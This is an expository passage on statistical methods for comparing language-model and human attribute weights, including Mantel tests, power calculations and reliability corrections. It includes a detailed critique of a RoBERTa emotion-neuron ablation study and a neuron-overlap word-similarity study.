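Once every attribute has a model weight and a human weight, a researcher can test whether the two sets of weights agree. Many comparisons between language models and people instead test whether the pairs of concepts that people judge similar are also similar in the model. The two tests can produce very different results and require different kinds of data.

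### Matching pairs and matching weights

A pairwise test correlates two dissimilarity matrices, so each data point is a pair of concepts. A weight-level test correlates two lists of weights, so each data point is an attribute. Suppose that, for people and for a model, the difference between two emotions is the sum of their differences on four attributes, each multiplied by a weight. These weights are invented:

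| Attribute | Human weight | Model weight |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8 | 8 |
| Arousal | 3 | 1 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |
| Expectedness | 1 | 3 |

The squares of the weights add up to 78 in both columns. If the attributes vary equally across pairs and do not correlate with one another, the correlation between the human and the model differences is

r = (8×8 + 3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3) / 78 = 0.95

Valence has by far the largest weight in both columns, so the pairwise test shows almost perfect agreement even though the other three attributes are in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the two lists of weights is only 0.2. The ordinary correlation is 0.86, but it falls to −1 without valence. Anyone who finds a match between weights should therefore check that it holds without the strongest attribute.

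The model's attribute weights can also match the human ones when its similarity judgements for individual pairs do not. For example, removing the valence neurons might reduce the model's accuracy more than removing those for any other attribute, and people might also rely mostly on valence. If the model nevertheless placed pride among the unpleasant emotions, its judgements would differ from people's on many of the 26 pairs that include pride, even though valence had the largest weight for both.

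Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, had recent models rate how related the words were in all 2,211 pairs of 67 words for objects, animals and people. They compared these ratings with the average ratings of eight people. GPT-5-mini matched people best, with a correlation of 0.776. The correlation was 0.859 for pairs within a category, such as cow and goat, and 0.626 for pairs from different categories, such as cow and phone. People rated eyes, ears and fingers as fairly similar to most animals, but most models did not. These results show which pairs the models and people disagree on, but they don't measure how much any attribute matters to the model.

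### Why 351 pairs are not 351 observations

Twenty-seven emotions make 351 pairs, but the valence differences for all these pairs come from 27 ratings. Each emotion appears in 26 pairs, so if raters misjudge the pleasantness of surprise, they shift 26 differences.

The number of pairs can be very misleading, as an extreme case shows. Suppose people find surprise equally unlike each of the other 26 emotions, and find those 26 all equally alike. Suppose also that surprise scores 9 on some attribute and every other emotion scores 1. The two matrices then agree perfectly across 351 pairs, and a test that treats the pairs as independent gives a p-value close to zero. But the matrices agree only because surprise is the odd one out in both. An emotion picked at random would match one time in 27, so the correct p-value is 0.037.

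The problem is milder when no concept stands out so sharply, but it remains. For two unrelated attributes whose ratings follow a bell curve, the correlation between their 351 differences varies about 1.7 times as widely as it would with 351 independent observations. A test that assumes independence will therefore produce far more false positives than the intended 5%.

The usual solution is the Mantel test, which shuffles the concept names. In the running example, this gave one chance in twelve for the four emotions. Twenty-seven emotions have too many orderings to try, so the researcher draws several thousand at random. The p-value is the share of these orderings, including the original, whose correlation is at least as high as the original order's.

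Each shuffle moves a concept's row and column together, so the shuffled matrix keeps the dependence between pairs that share a concept. The test needs enough concepts because six have only 720 orderings. Nili and colleagues' RSA software requires at least 20 concepts for this test.

Ogg and colleagues used ordinary Spearman correlations across pairs, with a strict correction for making 2,415 comparisons. The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the dependence between pairs. A correlation of 0.776 across 67 words would almost certainly remain significant in a Mantel test, which does account for that dependence. The 0.188 they report for BERT was also significant after their correction, but it is less certain to remain so in a Mantel test.

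The Mantel test can give too many false positives, as Guillot and Rousset (2011) showed with simulated maps in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*. They generated two unrelated variables that each varied smoothly from place to place, as temperature and altitude do, and measured both at 50 sites. Neighbouring sites had similar values on both variables, so the two matrices resembled each other. Shuffling the sites destroyed the smoothness, which made the original correlation look exceptional. With the smoothest maps, a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%, and up to 55% with 200 sites. The partial Mantel test, which adds a third matrix to control for geographical distance, barely helped.

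Li and colleagues' 27 emotions include near-synonyms, such as anger and annoyance or sadness and grief. Near-synonyms will get similar ratings on most attributes, but the Mantel test shuffles the emotion names, which separates them. A significant result may therefore show only that both matrices place near-synonyms close together.

A shuffle tests whether two matrices are related at all. Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much their correlation would vary with a different set of concepts. The bootstrap draws 27 emotions at random from the original 27, allowing repeats. If it draws joy twice, both new matrices contain a joy–joy pair with a difference of zero, which would inflate the correlation. On average, 13 of the 351 pairs match an emotion with itself in this way. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) leaves these pairs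 out.

Generalising to new people as well as new concepts means resampling both, but the simple way of doing this counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for it by also resampling people alone and concepts alone:

variance = 2 (V_people + V_concepts) − V_both

V_people and V_concepts each contain the noise once, and V_both contains it three times, so the result contains it once. Without the correction, the test is too cautious.

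### Why the sample size is the number of attributes

In a weight-level test, each data point pairs an attribute's human weight with its model weight, so 14 attributes give 14 data points. Measuring the model weights on more tasks or with more random seeds makes each point more precise but doesn't add any points.

Li and colleagues measured the model's weight for each of 14 attributes on 27 tasks, one per emotion. For each task, they correlated these weights with the human ones, and then tested whether the average of the 27 correlations was above zero. They justified treating the tasks as separate samples on the grounds that the tasks did not clearly differ. But every correlation used the same 14 human weights, and the more alike the tasks are, the closer they come to repeated measurements of the same 14 model weights.

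Suppose that human and model weights are unrelated in general, but that the 14 attributes in a study happen to give a correlation of 0.3. Fourteen unrelated attributes will produce a correlation at least that high about 15% of the time. If the correlation varies between tasks with a standard deviation of only 0.03, the t-test across 27 tasks gives

t = 0.3 / (0.03 / √27) = 52

The very small p-value correctly implies that the same 14 attributes would give a positive correlation on a 28th task, but it gives no information about whether a different 14 attributes would.

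*Statistical inference on representational geometries* measured this kind of error in simulations that used a small sample of concepts to compare two models that were equally good over a large pool. Tests that allowed for differences between people but not between concepts found a false difference more often as the number of people grew, reaching 60% of the time with 40 people. When the tests also resampled concepts, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. In a weight-level test, tasks take the place of people and attributes that of concepts, so adding tasks can make a chance result look more certain.

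A valid test first averages each attribute's model weight over all tasks and seeds, then computes a single correlation across attributes between these averages and the human weights. The p-value comes from shuffling the attribute names.

### How many attributes a study needs

The number of attributes needed depends on the size of the correlation. A standard calculation first converts the correlation r to a value z whose sampling error is close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of attributes:

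z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.47, close to the correlation that Li and colleagues report, z is 0.51. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the two-sided 5% level, z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations above zero. The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 ensures that 80% of samples fall above it. Therefore

n = (2.80 / 0.51)² + 3 ≈ 33

The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

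| True correlation | Attributes needed for 80% power | Power with 14 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | 18% |
| 0.47 | 33 | 39% |
| 0.60 | 19 | 63% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 95% |

With 14 attributes, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.47, a study of this size would miss it about three times in five, and any significant result would be an overestimate.

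More attributes also require more concepts. Ratings of 27 emotions on one attribute are 27 numbers, or 26 once the average is fixed, so at most 26 attributes can be uncorrelated with one another. A study of 33 attributes on 27 emotions would therefore include some that are correlated, which makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of attributes. If 14 attributes were seven pairs of near-duplicates, the effective sample size would be closer to seven.

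### Correcting for unreliable weights

Noise in either set of weights makes the correlation between them smaller. If the noise on the two sides is independent, then

r_observed = r_true × √(R_human × R_model)

where each R is a reliability between 0 and 1. Dividing by the square root reverses the effect. With an observed correlation of 0.47, a reliability of 0.80 for the human weights and 0.70 for the model weights, the corrected correlation is 0.47 / √0.56 = 0.63.

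R_human and R_model must be the reliabilities of the weights, not of the attribute ratings or the similarity judgements. To estimate R_human, a researcher can split the similarity judges into two halves, compute every attribute's human weight in each half, correlate the two lists across attributes and apply the Spearman–Brown formula. The same procedure gives R_model if the researcher splits the tasks or the seeds instead. The noise ceiling concerns the similarity judgements, so it is not one of these reliabilities.

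The correction increases the estimate without adding any evidence. With 33 attributes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 runs from 0.15 to 0.70. After correcting for reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, it runs from 0.20 to 0.94, and the p-value is unchanged. With reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 1.05, which is impossible and means that the weights are too noisy for the correction to be useful. Measuring the weights more reliably helps more than correcting the correlation, because it reduces the number of attributes needed. If the true correlation is 0.60, that number is 19 with perfectly reliable weights and about 37 with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70.

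The formula also assumes that errors in the human weights are unrelated to errors in the model weights. If the two sets of weights share errors, those errors can create a correlation between them, and the correction will enlarge it.

### The shared-ratings problem

Li and colleagues used the same attribute ratings to select neurons and to estimate human weights. This is a natural choice, since each attribute needs only one set of ratings, but it connects the two sides in the following way:

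1. People rate some attributes more consistently than others. For valence, 30 people rated every emotion directly. For attributes such as whether an event was expected, each person described an event that had caused one emotion and rated that event, so some emotions had as few as 11 raters, all describing different events.
2. The researcher ranks neurons by how closely they follow the ratings. If the ratings are mostly noise, so is the ranking, and ablating the selected neurons does little more damage than ablating random ones. The attribute gets a low model weight.
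3. The researcher compares the same noisy ratings with people's similarity judgements. The noise weakens the match, so the attribute gets a low human weight too.
4. Well-measured attributes keep their weights on both sides. Across all the attributes, the two lists of weights rise and fall together with the quality of the ratings.

The invented figures below show how large the effect can be. Each combination of high and low true weights appears twice, once with good ratings and once with poor ones. Poor ratings halve both weights.

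| Attribute | Ratings | True human weight | True model weight | Observed human weight | Observed model weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.4 | 8 | 0.4 | 8 |
| B | Good | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | Good | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| D | Good | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| E | Poor | 0.4 | 8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| F | Poor | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| G | Poor | 0.2 | 8 | 0.1 | 4 |
| H | Poor | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 2 |

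The true weights have a correlation of exactly 0, but the observed weights correlate at 0.47. Li and colleagues' correlation is the same size, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers and doesn't show that their result arose this way. The example does show that a correlation of that size can arise without any correspondence between the model and people.

Shared ratings can also create a correlation through chance errors in one sample. Suppose the raters happen to describe pleasant emotions as more expected than other raters would. The expectedness ratings then resemble the valence ratings. This raises the model's weight for expectedness, because the neuron ranking for expectedness includes some valence neurons, and it also raises the human weight, because valence matters to people.

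### Separating the two sides

The simplest protection against such accidents is to select the neurons using one group's ratings and estimate the human weights using another group's. A researcher with 30 raters can split them into two groups of 15, run the analysis, repeat it with the groups' roles swapped, and average the two results, although each half will be noisier than the full sample.

Separate raters do not solve the whole problem, because some attributes are hard for anyone to rate. Expectedness might be noisy in both groups and so get low weights on both sides. The researcher therefore also has to control for reliability. A partial correlation does this by removing the part of the correlation that reliability can account for:

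r_partial = (r_HM − r_HR × r_MR) / √((1 − r_HR²)(1 − r_MR²))

H stands for the human weights, M for the model weights and R for the reliability of the ratings. In the invented example, each set of observed weights correlates with the quality of the ratings at 0.69. Since 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.47, the numerator is about 0, and the apparent correspondence between the human and model weights disappears. Each control of this kind requires about one more attribute, so a study with two controls needs about 35 attributes instead of 33.

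Overlap between attributes can also make the human and model weights look more alike than they are, even with perfect ratings. Li and colleagues' list includes valence, likeness to a happy face and likeness to a sad face. If people and the model both used only valence, both would still get substantial weights for the two face attributes and low weights for attributes unrelated to valence. The two sets of weights would correlate highly, although people and the model shared only their use of valence. Estimating the human weights by joint regression and the model weights by ablating only unshared neurons reduces this risk.

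Researchers should decide in advance how many neurons to ablate. Li and colleagues tried seven cut-offs, and 0.473 was the highest correlation. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%. The risk is smaller here because the seven sets of neurons overlap heavily, but it is still above 5%. If a study has already tried several cut-offs, a shuffle test can correct for picking the best one. For each shuffle of the attribute names, the researcher computes the correlation at all seven cut-offs and keeps the highest. The researcher then compares the highest observed correlation with the highest correlations from the shuffles.

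A baseline of simple word vectors helps test whether the neurons add anything. GloVe, which predates modern language models, gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words occur near it. In Ogg and colleagues' pairwise test, GloVe vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.643, better than the ratings of Llama-3-8b (0.586) but worse than those of GPT-5-mini. Word co-occurrence alone can therefore produce much of the agreement between models and people, at least for concrete words and ratings of relatedness. To get a baseline weight for each attribute, the researcher can correlate the attribute's matrix with the GloVe distances between the emotion words. If these baseline weights match the human weights as well as the ablation weights do, the ablation weights' match is not evidence of anything specific to the model's neurons.

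The most demanding check is a test on new attributes. A researcher would make every choice using the original 14 attributes, including the ranking method, the cut-off and the controls, and then run the analysis once on the new ones. Drawing these at random from a long published list, such as Binder's 65, would prevent the researcher from favouring attributes likely to succeed. The list would also supply the 33 attributes needed according to the power calculation, provided the study used more than 27 concepts.

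## The emotion study: fourteen attributes in RoBERTa

Li and colleagues were the first to test directly whether a language model and people give the most weight to the same attributes. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model far smaller than current ones, which processes a whole text at once and predicts missing words. For each of 14 attributes, they set the corresponding neurons to zero and measured how much worse RoBERTa became at recognising 27 emotions in Reddit comments. They then compared these declines with the weights of the same attributes in people's similarity judgements. The average correlation was 0.473.

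The last preprint dates from March 2024, and the journal *iScience* published the study late that year. The published version has an additional author, K. A. Lindquist, whose theory of emotion the preprint cites. The main claim stayed the same. According to Tsinghua University's *Zhang Dan Research Group Publishes Study on Emotion Inference Mechanisms* (2024), the more an attribute matters to people, the worse the model does without that attribute's neurons. The numbers below come from the preprint.

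The study began with a dispute in psychology about where emotion concepts come from. Some psychologists think these concepts rest on bodily and sensory experience, and that words merely label them. Constructionists such as Lindquist think people learn much of what an emotion is from language. This is hard to test in people because nobody can remove a person's knowledge of one concept without affecting the rest. Patients with semantic dementia, who lose their general knowledge of concepts, can sort faces only into positive and negative, but the damaged part of the brain also connects to sensory areas. Magnetic stimulation of the brain is accurate only to about a centimetre. RoBERTa avoids both problems because it has no senses and researchers can switch off a single neuron.

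### From Reddit comments to trained prompts

The comments came from *GoEmotions*, a public dataset by Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in which 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, labeled 58,009 comments with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three did not agree on any label. Li and colleagues kept only the labels that most of a comment's raters had chosen. They turned the dataset into 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a comment expresses remorse, with 80% of the comments for training and 10% for testing.

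The trained prompt for each task had 100 artificial tokens. RoBERTa's input was a blank, then the prompt, then the comment. Training adjusted the prompt so that the model filled the blank correctly as often as possible. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, so each prompt had 76,800 trainable numbers. There were 12 prompts per emotion and 324 in all.

Average accuracy ranged from 68.04% for realization to 96.43% for gratitude. The preprint does not report the share of test comments for which "yes" was the correct answer, which is needed to interpret these figures. The label counts in GoEmotions imply that an average emotion applies to about 3% of comments, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 97% of the time. RoBERTa averaged 83% over the 27 tasks, so Li and colleagues probably tested it on a more even mix. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, guessing would give 50%,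 and accuracy for realization, relief (68.5%) and nervousness (71.6%) could fall by only about 20 points before reaching chance.

Some tasks also gave much noisier results than others. Admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief in GoEmotions. Across the 12 prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 points for admiration and 14 points for grief. A loss of a few points after ablation is therefore easy to detect for admiration but takes many runs to distinguish from noise for grief.

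RoBERTa did better on emotions that raters agreed about more, with a correlation of 0.797 across the 27 emotions. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned people's shared understanding of emotions. The preprint also gives a correlation of 0.631 for a different measure of agreement. Frequency could explain part of either correlation, since Demszky and colleagues found that raters tended to agree more on common emotions, which also have more comments to train on.

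The labels may have favoured valence. The GoEmotions raters picked emotions from a table that grouped them by sentiment and by whether people usually direct them at something. The instructions let raters ignore the grouping, but a rater who was unsure which of two labels fitted would probably have looked within one group. The labels may therefore separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions more cleanly than the comments do, and a prompt trained on them could pass this separation on to the activations.

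### Rating the 14 attributes

The attributes came from three theories of what an emotion concept contains, and each set had its own raters.

| Attributes | Raters | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal | 30 | How each emotion makes them feel |
| Likeness to a happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised or disgusted face | 30 | How well each emotion fits pictures of the face |
| Control, fairness, self-relativity, other-relativity, expectedness, non-novelty | 299 | An event that had made them feel one emotion |

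Each expression had one male and one female face, each an average of many photographs. For the last row, each person wrote at least 100 words about a situation in which they had felt an assigned emotion, identified the event that caused it and answered 38 questions about that event. Li and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together, and kept six of these groups. Self-relativity covers how much the event had to do with oneself, and other-relativity covers how much it had to do with other people.

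The method makes these six appraisal attributes uncorrelated across the 299 events, so they should overlap less than valence and likeness to a happy face do. Their averages for the 27 emotions can still correlate.

They are also the least certain, because each score is an average over only about 11 unrelated events. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) objects to such ratings because no two people can rate the same memory, so researchers cannot separate differences between events from differences between people. In that study, several people rated each of 270 invented scenarios instead.

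### Finding the neurons

RoBERTa has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For each attribute, Li and colleagues ranked all of these neurons by single-neuron RSA, using activations from the prompts without a comment.

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied which neurons prompts activate. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that prompts for different tasks activated similar neurons in RoBERTa's lower layers and more task-specific ones in its upper layers. The overlap between the neurons two prompts activated also helped to predict whether a prompt for one task would work on the other. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), the correlation between this overlap and how well prompts transferred between tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.71 when neurons with no task-specific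 skill were left out. The activations a prompt produces therefore reflect its task to some degree. For each of the 14 attributes, Li and colleagues found neurons that significantly followed it, and these neurons were spread over all 12 layers.

The rankings could include unimportant neurons because Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's value before the layer applies its curve f. RoBERTa's curve leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Suppose a neuron has a value of −1 for joy and −3 for fear. The dissimilarity matrix records a difference of 2, but after the curve the values are −0.16 and −0.004, so later layers receive nearly the same value for both emotions. Such a neuron can rank high for valence even though zeroing it would change very little.

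The main results use a cut-off of 4,000 neurons per attribute, at which the fourteen lists must overlap. At least 19,136 of their 56,000 places go to neurons that are already on another list. The attributes therefore cannot literally have distinct populations of neurons at this cut-off, although the preprint's abstract describes them that way. The lists could be fully separate only at 2,500 neurons or fewer per attribute.

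"Distinct" might instead mean that the lists overlap no more than unrelated ones would. Two lists of 4,000 neurons drawn at random from the model's 36,864 would share about 434 (4,000 × 4,000 / 36,864). The preprint plots the rankings, which look fairly different, but gives no counts of shared neurons. The lists for valence and for likeness to a happy face probably share many more than 434, because a neuron that follows one will usually follow the other.

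### Zeroing them

Li and colleagues then put the prompts back in front of the test comments and set the top neurons for one attribute to zero. They did this for the top 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 neurons, each time comparing the accuracy with that of a model missing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

On most of the 27 tasks, removing the selected neurons hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones, and the difference was largest when 4,000 neurons were removed. The study did not use the test comments to choose the neurons, which rules out the most obvious form of double dipping. However, it used the same prompts to select the neurons and to instruct the model during the test. Training new prompts from different random starts would have made the test fully independent.

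Twelve of the fourteen attributes had a significant effect, the exceptions being self-relativity and likeness to a disgusted face. An attribute counted if its effect was significant at any of the seven cut-offs, so the twelve may not all have been significant at the same one. Li and colleagues did correct for multiple comparisons across all 98 combinations of attribute and cut-off.

The random neurons matched the selected ones in number, but the preprint does not mention matching them by layer. This is less of a concern because the attribute neurons were not all in one part of the model.

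A more serious doubt is that zeroing the fairness neurons might hurt performance because it removes information about emotions in general, not because the model uses fairness. The selected neurons all respond to the 27 prompts in an orderly way, whereas many random neurons may hardly respond to emotion at all. A researcher could test this by zeroing neurons that distinguish the 27 emotions equally well but follow none of the 14 attributes. The same doubt applies to *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), which found that zeroing emotion-related components sharply reduced the emotion in a model's output, while zeroing random ones hardly did.

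Li and colleagues report 34,020 selective ablations, but 14 attributes, 27 tasks, 12 prompts and seven cut-offs make 31,752. Fifteen attributes would give the larger number. It may be a slip, or they may have counted one random set for each task, prompt and cut-off as a fifteenth condition. If they did, all 14 attributes shared the same random set, although the preprint describes a random control for every operation. Sharing would exaggerate the significance of the results for each task, because the 168 comparisons (14 attributes times 12 prompts) would contain only 12 different random results. It would not affect the correlation with human weights, because subtracting the same number from all 14 losses does not change the correlation.

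### The human weights and four mismatches

To measure the human weights, 61 English speakers rated the similarity of the 27 emotions and "neutral" on a scale from 1 to 9. All 28 words stayed on the screen throughout, with black borders around the two to compare, so participants judged every pair in the same context. Nobody told them what to base their ratings on. The 28 words make 378 pairs, of which Li and colleagues used the 351 between emotions.

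The researchers estimated the weights by one-at-a-time RSA and tested them by resampling both people and emotions 1,000 times. Unlike the correlation with the model, these results therefore account for variation due to the choice of emotions. Twelve attributes were again significant, but not the same 12.

| | Significant for people | Not significant for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant for RoBERTa** | 10 attributes | Arousal, other-relativity |
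| **Not significant for RoBERTa** | Self-relativity, disgusted face | None |

Ten of the 14 attributes are on both the list of significant attributes for people and the list for the model, which is about what chance would produce. If each list left out two attributes at random, the lists would share 12 × 12 / 14, or 10.3, attributes on average. The overlap therefore doesn't support the idea that the model and people weigh attributes alike, and any evidence for that has to come from the sizes of the weights.

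Li and colleagues interpret the mismatches as signs of what language can and cannot do. They suggest that knowledge of self-relativity and of likeness to a disgusted face may become useful only when combined with sensory information or other mental processes, but say their evidence cannot settle whether this is so.

The differences between the model and people may have more mundane explanations. Duplicate neurons could have compensated for the zeroed ones, and a joint regression might have given arousal some weight in people's judgements. An attribute with a small weight in both the model and people can easily reach significance in one and just miss it in the other, so a non-significant result does not show that the weight is zero. The preprint does not test whether any of the four attributes differs significantly between the model and people.

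### A correlation across 14 attributes

At 4,000 neurons, the correlation between the model's weights and the human weights averaged 0.473 over the 27 tasks, with a standard error of 0.030. A test of whether this average was above zero gave t(26) = −16.714 (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The minus sign presumably comes from coding a loss of accuracy as a negative number.

The tiny p-value depends on treating the 27 tasks as 27 independent samples. Li and colleagues justified this with Hartigan's dip test, which checks for more than one peak in a distribution. They ran it on the 27 losses for each attribute and cut-off, 98 tests in all, and found no evidence of separate clusters. But losses can differ a great deal between tasks without forming clusters. The test is also very conservative. Its smallest p-value was 0.127, whereas 98 independent tests with evenly spread p-values would usually produce one near 0.01.

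The tasks all share the same 14 human weights, so even conclusive evidence that they were alike would not have made them independent. According to *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, adding independent units to an experiment usually improves the design more than adding observations within each unit.

The preprint's figures show the dependence, because the correlations vary only about half as much as independent samples would. A standard error of 0.030 across 27 tasks corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 (both on the transformed scale that such tests use). If each task had used a fresh set of 14 attributes, sampling error alone would have produced a standard deviation of 1/√11, or 0.30.

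The calculations that follow are not Li and colleagues' own. Taking 0.473 as a single correlation across 14 attributes gives

t = 0.473 × √12 / √(1 − 0.473²) = 1.86

With 12 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one.

In the study's favour, Li and colleagues predicted a positive correlation in advance and used a one-sided test, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. Also, 0.473 is an average of 27 correlations, each of which contains the noise of a single task. Averaging the losses over the tasks before correlating them would remove much of that noise and should give a higher correlation. Judging by how much the correlations vary between tasks, it might be around 0.54, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.05. This estimate is rough because it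 assumes that the noise is about equal for all attributes and tasks.

The choice of cut-off, however, weakens the evidence, because 0.473 was the highest of seven values. Multiplying the one-sided p-value by seven would raise it from 0.04 to 0.31, but this overcorrects because the seven sets of neurons overlap.

The selected neurons also did the most damage compared with random ones at the 4,000 cut-off. Choosing it for that reason would have been legitimate, because the damage is measured without the human weights. If Li and colleagues had announced this rule beforehand, the correlation at 4,000 would not need correcting for the other six cut-offs.

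Overlap among the attributes weakens the result further. If the 14 attributes contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the two-sided p-value for the correlation of 0.473 would be about 0.17 instead of 0.09. Shared ratings could also have inflated the correlation, most likely through the appraisals, because there were so few events per emotion.

None of this makes the correlation likely to be false. A study with 14 attributes would miss a true correlation of this size more often than it would find one, so a p-value of 0.09 is about what a real but moderate relationship would produce. Chance and shared ratings could easily produce it too, and the study's data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The evidence that the two orders of attributes match is therefore weak, although the published p-value makes it look overwhelming.

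### The ablation result and the stated limits

The ablation result does not share this weakness, because the claim is only that RoBERTa recognises emotions less well without these particular neurons than without random ones. The claim does not extend to attributes that nobody measured, so testing the same neurons on 27 tasks with 12 prompts each is a sensible way to check it. The 324 comparisons for each attribute are not fully independent either, since the tasks share comments and the prompts share a model. But the effect appeared in most tasks and with several different numbers of neurons removed, which would be surprising if it came from a few unlucky random sets.

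So RoBERTa depends on neurons that Li and colleagues found through human ratings of emotions, even though it learned from text alone. This result bears most directly on the dispute in psychology, because it shows that text contains enough information to recognise emotions, at least in short written comments. It is less certain that the model depends on twelve separate attributes, because the lists must overlap considerably and some of the attributes closely resemble one another.

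Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that their results support the constructionist account of human emotions, but they qualify this claim. They accept that people may recognise emotions through bodily and sensory experience as well as language, and they interpret the mismatches as a sign that language only partly supports the task. They say it is difficult to verify any causal mechanism in the human brain conclusively, and propose using language models to test ideas that researchers would then examine in people. One such study would check whether activity in brain areas that combine information from faces, voices and words resembles a language model's activations.

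The correlation would be easier to improve than the brain comparison. The data and code are public, and the preprint's supplement reports how reliable the ratings of each attribute were, so anyone could correct for reliability and for the choice of cut-off without collecting new judgements. A figure in the preprint compares people's similarity judgements for pairs of emotions with distances between the GloVe vectors for the emotion words, but the weights of the 14 attributes still lack a GloVe baseline.

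## Further tests with words, emotions and personality traits

Li and colleagues' 14 attributes were too few to show whether a model and people rank attributes in the same order. Later studies have used everyday nouns, personality traits and other lists of emotions, and several have tested newer and larger models than RoBERTa. Between them, they examine whether neurons track an attribute, whether the model uses those neurons, whether it depends on some attributes more than others, and whether this order matches people's.

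### Neurons shared by related words

If a model treats cats and dogs as alike, many of the neurons that detect one should also detect the other. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertLens*, turned this idea into a measure of similarity. They gave a model sentences about each word and kept the neurons whose average precision for that word exceeded a threshold. For two words with sets of neurons A and B, they then computed the Jaccard index:

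J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If "cat" and "dog" had 1,000 neurons each and shared 600, J would be 600/1,400, or 0.43. If "cat" and "daffodil" shared only 100, it would be 100/1,900, or 0.05.

In the 2025 preprint, Fedzechkina and colleagues correlated this overlap with human ratings for 1,000 pairs of words from the MEN dataset, which measures how related words are, not just how similar. They used three models from the Pythia family, which were trained on the same text in the same order and differ only in size. The threshold of 0.5 gave the highest agreement with the human ratings.

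| Compared with the MEN ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons, 70 million parameters | 0.70 |
| Shared neurons, 1 billion parameters | 0.77 |
| Shared neurons, 12 billion parameters | 0.79 |
| Word embeddings, best result | 0.25 |
| Other people | 0.84 |

The neurons were fairly stable. In a pilot study, the researchers drew new sentences for each word eight times, and the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by about 0.8. It made little difference which of three language models wrote the sentences. This is good evidence for the first claim, but only for whole concepts such as "cat", not for attributes such as animacy.

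The published version reports that the shared neurons agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. It also reports that these neurons did significantly better than both sentence embeddings and features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.25 probably exaggerates the advantage of neurons over embeddings. The word embeddings came from the last layer of a model given each word without context. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the last layers of such models were almost never the best place to read a word's properties, and even GloVe vectors scored much higher than 0.25 in Ogg and colleagues' test of relatedness. A fairer baseline would average a middle layer's activations over the same sentences used to select the neurons.

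Even weak models agreed with people. The smallest Pythia model averaged 27% on eight standard benchmarks and the largest only 32%, yet both came fairly close to the human figure. The relationships between words also appeared early in training, at around step 4,000 of 143,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues accept that the test may be so easy that it does not distinguish between models.

### Sentences that share a topic

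A small model could learn early which topics go together. Sentences about beaches often mention sand, and vice versa. A neuron that responds to seaside scenes would score well for both words, even if it detected neither beaches nor sand. MEN raters would call the two words highly related, so the overlap would match their ratings.

Fedzechkina and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they used more negative sentences. The selected sets of neurons became less stable, and one reason they suggest is that some of these sentences also concern the target word. If the positive sentences for one word also concern related words, that would make the words share neurons.

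Two of their results bear on the topic explanation. At the first training checkpoint, when the model had learned almost nothing, the overlap did not correlate significantly with human ratings. The sentences alone therefore do not produce the agreement, but what the model later learns could still be topics. The comparison with sentence embeddings is more relevant, because a sentence's embedding should also reflect its topic. However, neurons are selected by contrasting each word's sentences with sentences about other words, which removes whatever all the sentences have in common. A plain comparison of embeddings does not do this, so it may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to neurons.

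A researcher could test this directly by correlating the MEN ratings with the number of words that two sets of sentences share, which requires no model, and then measuring how much the shared neurons add. The researcher could also repeat the study with SimLex-999, where neurons that detect topics would do worse because the raters ignored mere association.

For relatedness, the topic explanation is only partly a rival. Words that occur in the same situations are related, and a model that has learned this has learned something true about how people see them. But the explanation does challenge the stronger reading, in which the shared neurons represent properties that cats and dogs have in common.

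The researchers also did not change any activations in the preprint. They considered activating the neurons shared by "animal" and "dog" and reading what the model then wrote, but earlier work had shown that the outcome depends on how many neurons are activated, and they had no clear prediction to test. That earlier work did steer generated text with neurons selected in the same way, so the Pythia models plausibly use the neurons selected in the preprint. An ablation would settle whether they do. If they do, removing the neurons shared by "cat" and "dog" should make a model worse at handling both words than removing the same number of random neurons would, and the model should still handle "daffodil" normally.

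### Categories and their members

The same sets of neurons allowed a test of whether the model groups concepts into categories. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose ten categories with four members each, such as "animal" with "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah". They took the neurons that all four members share and calculated what percentage of them also belong to the category word:

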